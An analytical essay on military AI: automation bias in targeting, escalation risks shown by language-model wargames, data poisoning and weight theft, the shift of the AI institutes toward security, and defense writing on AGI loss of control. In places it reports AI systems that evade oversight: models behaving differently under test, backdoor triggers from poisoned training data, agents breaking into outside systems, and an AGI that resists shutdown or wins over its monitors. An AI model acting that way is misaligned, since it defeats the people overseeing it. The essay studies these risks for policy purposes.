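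David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is clear when a machine fires a weapon, but much less clear when it selects which 50 of 5,000 possible targets a commander sees.

Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed at least 157 people, most of them students. People quickly suspected AI, but later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*. NOTUS reports that the data labeled the school as military. If so, corrigibility would not have saved the students, because an obedient system would have passed on the wrong label and nobody would have known to correct it. A responsible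 commander could have approved the strike in good faith. The House bill would, for five years, require commanders to verify targets against a second source that doesn't come exclusively from AI. That could prevent such a mistake if the second source is more recent than the first.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for it. Patriot crews in 2003 trusted their system too much. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

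*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

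People who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them more likely to defer to it. But these rates include sensible switches in response to correct advice.

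The participants were also civilians. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. The cadets switched a little more than half as often as the civilians. (The paper's text and tables give different rates, but the ratio is similar in both.) The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when told the adviser was well tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians.

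Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, which is encouraging. But the description the cadets responded to was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In the field, that description would come from the Pentagon's testers. Officers who take test results seriously will judge AI well only if the results are accurate, and the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office make accurate results less likely.

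Taking a 12-minute survey for course credit is also not much like making decisions in a war. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use the models under stress and in a hierarchy. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. So as a targeting system improves, the people checking it may become worse at catching the remaining errors.

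Evidence from real operations is thin and disputed. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated recommendations from Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, as though they were human decisions. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept, which would make it more a failure of command than of operators' attention. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

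### The comparison with soldiers

Project Ploughshares asks whether an operator has meaningful control when approving a decision by a neural network whose reasoning the operator can't grasp. Officers can reply that they have always commanded soldiers whose thinking they can't inspect. Armies still hold platoon leaders responsible for what their soldiers do, and leaders rely on training, clear orders, supervision and the soldiers' past performance. By this reasoning, a commander needs to know how well a system performs and where it fails, but can leave its internal steps to the engineers. The defense official who spoke to NOTUS likewise placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself."

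The reply is right that people can use something responsibly without understanding every part of it. But a commander knows a great deal about soldiers simply from being human, such as how fear and exhaustion affect them, and has no such intuition about a language model. That leaves the model's record, which is a poor guide if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. (Soldiers also behave better during inspections, but their officers know this and have some idea by how much.)

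Soldiers are also accountable. They can face a court-martial, and they have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Wesley and Poynton concede that a machine can't feel guilt or testify before Congress. They accept more autonomy than most critics would, but they ask for "understandable systems" and would ban any whose actions people can't predict, audit or reconstruct.

With a machine, then, the commander bears the whole burden. The threat of punishment gives the commander a reason to be careful, but it doesn't change what the machine has learned to do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That would be fair only if the person had enough time, and enough information from sources other than the AI, to refuse.

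## Escalation and nuclear stability

Military AI can lead to a war that neither side wants, even when it works exactly as intended and commanders remain in charge. Security scholars have analyzed this danger more fully than any other in the debate, especially where it involves nuclear weapons. Lohn and Geist (2018) warned in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a nuclear weapon.

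The worry is about *strategic stability*, which exists when rivals have no strong incentive to provoke one another. During the Cold War, it depended on each superpower's *second strike*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a crisis, a state that doubts its second strike has a reason to fire first rather than wait and risk losing its missiles.

### Speed and signals

Suppose two navies order their drones to return fire without human approval. One side fires a warning shot, and the other side's drones classify it as an attack and fire back. Ships are sinking before either government learns of the first shot, even though every drone has followed its orders.

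RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, which is risky because it leaves less time to correct a misunderstanding.

Militaries may accept this risk because they fear being slower than a rival that automates. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre expects this pressure to leave people unable to supervise everything the machines do.

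Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate. If an admiral pulls ships back as a peace offering, software built to predict attacks may classify the move as preparation for one. They suggest that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that both sides know an attack on a crewed ship or aircraft would kill people and demand a response.

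### Finding hidden missiles

Russia and China keep many of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers so that an enemy can't target them. Geist and Lohn (2018) asked whether AI could make these launchers vulnerable by combining data from many sensors. Their RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, was based on three workshops with nuclear and AI experts.

Even after a launcher is found, it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. In open country, the area it might reach grows with the square of the flight time, so a weapon that takes ten minutes has to cover about 11 times as much ground as one that takes three. Geist and Lohn calculated that destroying one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads on submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby. Even AI that is excellent at finding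 launchers would therefore be most threatening when combined with weapons based close to them. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons at a distance.

The experts disagreed about whether the AI could track the launchers. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent researcher on neural networks that produce realistic fakes, thought that the hiding side could fool it.

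Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks would make a disarming strike rational, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one that gets through could do intolerable damage. A simple calculation supports him. If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will survive.

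But the defender can expect to be left with one launcher out of 100, and it may respond by building more missiles or by preparing to fire them as soon as it detects an attack. Geist and Lohn report that Russia, worried about its mobile missiles, has reinvested in large silo-based ones that it might have to launch while an American attack was still under way. So AI could make a crisis more dangerous even if no attacker trusted it enough to try a disarming strike.

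Even a system that doesn't work could cause that fear. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to be destabilizing. If the United States built one to find a minor nuclear power's few launchers, Russia and China might expect it to be used against them next. Weisiger nearly agrees. He thinks military AI will be politically destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it.

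### False alarms and the "dead hand"

A state that plans to launch under attack needs a reliable warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Geist and Lohn think AI could make such errors rarer. But there has never been a nuclear exchange, so developers have no data from a real one to train the software on. An enemy might also discover a pattern of launches that the software would classify as harmless. Workshop participants expected the greatest danger just after a new capability arrived, before its users understood its limits.

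Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response chosen in advance. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI leave a president too little time to detect an attack, make a considered decision and transmit orders. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described their proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

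*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them, so an enemy can't hope that a frightened president will hold back.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue." Geist and Lohn's distinction between two kinds of danger helps explain why. Automatic retaliation is well suited to deterring an attack out of the blue. In a crisis, however, leaders move nuclear forces to send signals and accidents become more likely, so automatic retaliation is "a recipe for disaster." An automatic system in 1983 would have had no officer like Petrov to judge the warning false.

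Submarines also weaken the argument about time, because they would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate later. But they don't solve the problem of an attack that kills everyone authorized to order retaliation. The Soviet Union had the same worry and reportedly considered a fully automatic system nicknamed "Dead Hand." According to Geist and Lohn, it seems to have chosen a version called Perimetr, which passes launch authority to field commanders but still requires a person to make the decision.

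Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and provides no means of verification, and Biden has since left office. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) still counted the United States and China in August 2026 among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have made some such commitment. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

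A fully automatic dead hand would violate the commitment, but software that issues the warning or draws up the options a president sees would not.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are the most likely source of such options, and several teams have tested what they choose in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run a fictional nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. They repeated this ten times for each of five models in each of three starting scenarios.

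All five models escalated at first and tended to build up their militaries. Nuclear attacks were rare. In a scenario that began with no conflict, they made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. The figure was about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training and whose stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models.

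Payne, a scholar at King's College London, ran longer and more elaborate games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides publicly declared what they intended to do and then acted at the same time. Their actions didn't have to match their declarations. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

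At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time, and no model ever chose even a minimal concession. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule pushed already extreme moves by GPT-5.2 to the top of the escalation scale.

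GPT-5.2's behavior depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. When a deadline made defeat certain unless it acted, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. An evaluator who had tested it only in crises without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

The rules of the game also encouraged aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so the 95 percent figure is partly a result of what the game rewarded. One of the two leaders also had a written profile describing him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

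*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used an even more extreme design, telling models to win a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. It presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked about nuclear use directly. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in at least 83 percent of runs under every condition. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt.

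Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, removed the incentive to win. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked eight models each resulting question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. They chose nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

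The length of Payne's games may explain part of the difference between his result and this one. They lasted about 16 turns on average, so each involved some 31 decisions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of decisions, independently each time, nearly half of such games would include at least one use. The incentives and momentum of a long crisis could account for much of the remaining difference.

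The models' answers were also unstable, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use one as an adviser. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

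Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict such models are premature. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model and added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation. Its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times per ten simulations, stopped. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48 percent.

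The sensitivity to wording that allows a simple fix can also make a model more likely to escalate. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt saying that the nation's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by eight percentage points. Officers in a real crisis would very likely type something similar.

None of these experiments can show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Nobody has proposed letting a chatbot decide, and the experiments did not include a president who could reject its advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that such games mirror how leaders or states behave. These experiments are more useful for finding faults before a military staff uses a model, such as advice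 that changes when the scenario has a deadline, is written in another language or is run a second time.

### Aligned systems on opposite sides

Even if every model in Payne's games had been perfectly aligned with its government's goals, the two governments would still have wanted the same territory, and an accident that one side mistook for an attack could still have started a war. For strategists, the danger lies in the relationship between states, so fixing each system separately doesn't remove it.

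Alignment researchers mostly study whether one developer's system does what people intend. The off-switch game has one robot and one person, and the blackmail experiment has one company. Safety researchers' model of an AI race includes several competitors, but it covers how carefully they build AI, not how their systems interact in a crisis.

Training a model to behave well still helps, as the gap between GPT-4-Base and the safety-trained models suggests. But GPT-5.2 lost when its opponents learned to expect its restraint and escalated because of it. Payne suspects that this restraint came from training on human feedback. Testing a single system can miss this problem, since a tester who looked only at GPT-5.2's moves would have approved of them.

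Strategists, for their part, have overlooked the risk of machines with their own aims. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside as having little relevance to nuclear strategy, reasoning that it would either save or destroy humanity, and the experts at their workshops worried instead about fallible tools. Scharre now treats both problems together, and in his essay on war at machine speed he also warns of AI that secretly works against its users.

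Some safety researchers study how multiple AI systems interact. Before working with the wargaming scholar Jacquelyn Schneider on the 2024 wargame, Gabriel Mukobi used a variant of the board game Diplomacy to measure cooperation between models. In 2025, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and dozens of co-authors described how groups of AI systems can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

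*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* notes that there is no way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. At RAND's final workshop, most participants who discussed limits on AI itself doubted that such limits were feasible or desirable. Experts at an earlier workshop thought governments might have more success monitoring the sensors an AI system would need.

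## Hostile use, theft and the move from "safety" to "security"

Wars can start by accident, but security agencies spend most of their effort on people who intend harm. For them, the obvious danger from AI is an enemy who has it. Safety researchers use the term *misuse* when a person uses an AI system to do harm. Part of the problem is that the system may obey that person perfectly.

### What an adversary can do with a model, or to one

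A capable model can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the signatories of an industry letter expected AI-driven cyberattacks to become more numerous and complicated within months. The fear with biological weapons is that a model could guide someone through laboratory steps that used to require years of training. One person could also use a model to write disinformation for thousands of fake accounts in any language.

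Evaluators measure such dangers as *uplift*, the difference a model makes to what people can do. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task using ordinary web searches, and 25 of 100 complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, is seeking comments on how to measure it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI.) Uplift studies can't measure harm that a model does on its own initiative, because they always have a person doing the task.

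An enemy can also copy the model. Its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored as computer files. A thief who copies them has the whole model and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. It is also possible to copy a model through its outputs, without a break-in. This is called *distillation*, and Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of doing it.

*Data poisoning* means planting material in the text a model learns from. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. For the largest model they tested, the planted text was 0.00016 percent of the training data, so spot checks would almost never find it.

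In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that states perceive a threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. If estimated intent is zero, so is the perceived threat, however great the capability. Security institutions are organized around this formula. Intelligence officers estimate both factors, counterintelligence officers catch thieves, and export controls and clearances keep sensitive technology and information from enemies. These practices apply to the misuse of AI with little change, but they have no obvious application to a biased hiring program, because nobody intended the harm.

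Safety researchers share much of this concern. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on misuse, in which a user means to do something the developer doesn't want, and misalignment, in which the AI itself means to. Some defenses work against both. For example, making a model's weights hard to copy hinders a spy trying to steal them as well as a model trying to copy itself elsewhere.

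Vetting users helps only against misuse. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, because the agents' own developers were testing them and would have passed any vetting.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore "all the risks," according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defense and foreign policy officials. In June, the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

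The table is based on three documents from the time: the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle's (2025) letter to Parliament, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of his department | Nothing by name, but none of its six tasks mentions safety, alignment or loss of control |
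| Continued | Research on chemical, biological and cyber risks | Voluntary agreements with developers, and tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks |
| Added | A criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office | Assessments of adversaries' AI, including hidden backdoors; resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change," and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The mandate narrowed, though the daily work probably changed less. The press release mentions only dangers from people who misuse AI. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. In July 2025 the institute acted on this by launching the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research.

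There was continuity in the United States too. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change as keeping the same core mission under a new name. The old institute had already set up a task force on AI and national security in November 2024, and the task force still operates. ExecutiveGov reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards.

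The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," which makes it hard to justify work on dangers that have yet to appear. It also asked CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments studied covert behavior in an American model, and much the same tests would work in both cases, even though the testers suspect different parties.

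CAISI became much less open a year after the renaming. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that in November the pause was still in force, the center had no permanent head, and it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still publishes guidance on methods, such as the draft on uplift.

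### Claude Mythos Preview and the weaknesses in cryptography

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organizations to find and repair flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but not clearly better in practice at finding them.

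The restriction was short. On June 9 Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In September OpenAI similarly limited the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound very capable, but Epoch AI's finding suggests that Anthropic's warning was more than advertising.

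The government adopted a similar arrangement on June 2 in Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold. Participating developers then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it. The order sets no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

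In July, Anthropic was still publishing research on its models' ability to find weaknesses in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

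Later discoveries did affect cryptography in use. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics. It cited recent disclosures by AI companies (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

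Officials also said there was no immediate threat, and the two messages together confused even cybersecurity experts. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why both messages can be right. Some secrets will get out if the years they must stay secret, plus the years it will take to switch encryption, add up to more than the years until someone can break the old encryption. An embassy that must keep its cables secret for ten years and needs three years to switch has a problem even if the break is 12 years away, because an enemy can record cables sent before the switch and read them later.

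Security researchers routinely report flaws privately and publish them after a fix, so much of this was normal practice. It was less normal for the companies to give no date for publishing the details, or to agree with the government on what the public would learn. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so other countries may wonder what it will do with the information before everyone has switched.

### Whether AI has been "securitized"

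In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of *securitization*, the process by which an issue becomes a matter of security. A speaker, usually someone in authority, presents something as an existential threat to a thing people value, such as the nation. If the relevant audience accepts this, the speaker can justify measures that would otherwise break the rules of normal politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Until then, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move." The theory leaves open whether the threat is real.

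The clearest claim that AI poses an existential threat came from AI researchers and executives, who in May 2023 signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kyle came close to such a claim when he spoke of people who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life." Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did nearly the opposite, complaining that others had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security." In December 2026, officials worked hard to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes one of them saying the words in its title.

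**Did an audience accept it?** Industry accepted the December warning. Eight large technology companies endorsed the NSA's advice within a day, and investors sold Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Congress has been harder to convince, at least about secrecy. In a June letter, Republican senator Ted Budd had questioned the order to stop publishing (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised CAISI's public work, including its research on security flaws in Chinese models. So he accepted that there was a threat, but not that it justified keeping the results from the public.

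For Buzan and colleagues, it was enough that the audience would tolerate exceptional measures, whether or not any followed. Still, the secrecy is unusual for a consumer product. Besides the classified test and the unpublished reviews, the White House finalized a framework for testing frontier models in August and had not released it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

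Government compulsion has hardly increased. In 1946, Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret by law, no matter who discovered it, whereas the AI companies presented withholding their methods as their own decision. Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to volunteer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that when Trump and six companies signed the White House accord in September, he called it morally binding and told the industry to police itself.

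AI in the United States is therefore about half securitized. The public has lost access to information, as usually happens when an issue becomes a matter of national security, but the government has not gained the binding powers that usually come with that change.

### The argument over adopting security language

Some safety advocates think they should use the language of security anyway, because officials listen to it. The record partly supports them. The Trump administration kept the American institute when it could have closed it. In May 2026 the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier push for innovation without guardrails. The September accord asks companies to monitor their models' alignment as well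 as cyber and biological risks. Trump had resisted safety rules until then, and it took a series of break-ins by AI agents, widely seen as a security problem, to get alignment into a document signed by the president.

There is less evidence that security language brings money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The British institute is now called a security institute, but the government committed £100 million to its forerunner in 2023, when the official word was still "safety". According to the Associated Press, some people hope that bringing CAISI's officials closer to the White House will attract more funding.

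Critics have a stronger case on secrecy. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that independent research centers whose staff already hold clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. That would keep dangerous details secret without requiring everyone to trust a single agency.

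Secrecy can also go further than the danger justifies. There are good reasons not to publish a method for breaking encryption that banks still use. Those reasons don't apply to a finding that a model flatters its users or cheats on tests, and publishing that finding could help other developers fix their own models.

Security language also encourages rivalry. The Commerce Department expects CAISI to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards." That goal fits poorly with sharing information about accidents with Chinese testers, which the office might otherwise do and which is the kind of cooperation Richard Danzig recommended. Advocates of security language can answer that rivals will make the same discoveries whatever Americans call their institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI gave much the same reason for looking for weaknesses in cryptography. The two companies found them independently,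 so a third could too.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, warning that cyber vulnerabilities in frontier models themselves threaten national security. AI Now is an unusual critic of the turn to security because it used a security argument. Groups worried about bias can't make that argument, and the British institute dropped bias from its work.

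Harms that involve no spy or hacker also happen in war, and the strike on the girls' school in southern Iran was apparently one.

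## Superintelligence and loss of control in defense writing

In 2018, Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside as having little to do with nuclear strategy. Professors at military colleges now write about it for officers. They usually begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental tasks, and expect superintelligence, which would far exceed people, to follow soon after. Some defense writers see AGI mainly as a weapon that a rival might get first, some as a change in the balance of power, and a few as an actor with aims of its own.

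### A weapon, a shift in power or an actor

James Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, writes about AGI as a weapon in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He predicts that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose the decisive early battles, because thousands of drone swarms would fight too fast for a staff to follow. If a swarm of 10,000 drones assigned to ten targets lost 1,000 drones at the first, software would reassign the rest at once. The commander would contribute a statement of intent, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, that staff officers prepare before the war. This would be the commander's last order to the system, although Lacey wants people to keep the decision to start a war.

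Lacey assumes that the machines stay aligned, though he recognizes that this takes work. He warns that the system would pursue the commander's intent "ruthlessly and without moral or humane considerations" unless officers wrote those considerations in. Alignment researchers have the same worry about any objective that leaves out something people took for granted. But Lacey also expects the system to reprogram itself during the fighting and perhaps become ten times better by the end of the first day. Officers would then have tested only the original version, and he offers no way to check that later versions interpret the intent the same way.

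Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Marine Corps University Press, treats AGI as both a weapon and an actor. (He uses "AGI" for what most writers call superintelligence.) He writes that nuclear weapons "do as they are told," whereas AGI could turn on its operators without their noticing. In his opening scenario, an American AGI takes over the country's defenses in 2030, supposedly to stop a Chinese one. Within 12 hours the Chinese system judges this a threat, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology, leaving neither country sure who won.

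Zweibelson borrows much of this from Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares. His advice is more conventional. He wants export controls, better security at AI labs, and a lead of one or two years over China to allow time to reduce the risks. Yet he also argues that people could not tell whether a superintelligence was protecting, deceiving or imprisoning them. In that case, a longer lead would help only if researchers used it to find a way to tell. He discusses having weaker, trusted models guard the stronger one, but warns that the stronger model may win them over.

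Weisiger expects AGI to shift military power, but by less than its enthusiasts think. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, which limits what intelligence can achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a genius playing against someone who chooses at random wins one game in three, the same as a child would. Germany defeated France in 1940 by taking a risk that could have ended with its own army surrounded, and Weisiger thinks AGI might find the best gamble available but could not make it safe. The rock-paper-scissors example slightly understates the stronger side's advantage, because both players have the same three moves, while opposing armies have different options.

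Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit. He treats this as a fault in a tool and does not consider whether the AGI might have its own aims. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, similarly sees a great deal of hype in technologists' claims about AI and strategic stability.

### RAND's five problems

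Mitre (2025) brought the three views together in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his March testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He based it on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He asked the senators what the government would do if a lab announced a model equivalent to a million of the world's best programmers.

| Problem | What might happen | Source of the harm |
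| --- | --- | --- |
| Wonder weapons | A first cyberattack disables the enemy's ability to retaliate | The state that gets AGI first |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what wins wars, for example by favoring hiders over finders | States that adapt faster |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches an amateur in making a dangerous weapon | The amateur |
| Artificial entities | An AGI acts against its designers' intentions and resists shutdown | The AGI |
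| Instability | Fear of a rival's breakthrough leads to a preemptive attack | Governments that misjudge each other |

Only the fourth problem requires a machine with agency, and Mitre cites Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony to another Senate subcommittee for the most extreme version of it. In effect, Mitre added one problem from the safety field to four that security scholars already knew how to study. He did not rank the five, but the Washington Times (2025) led its report with the "wonder weapons."

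The fourth problem may matter more than its place as one of five suggests, because the others can make it worse. For example, a government that fears a rival's wonder weapon has a reason to skip the checks that might reveal a misaligned system.

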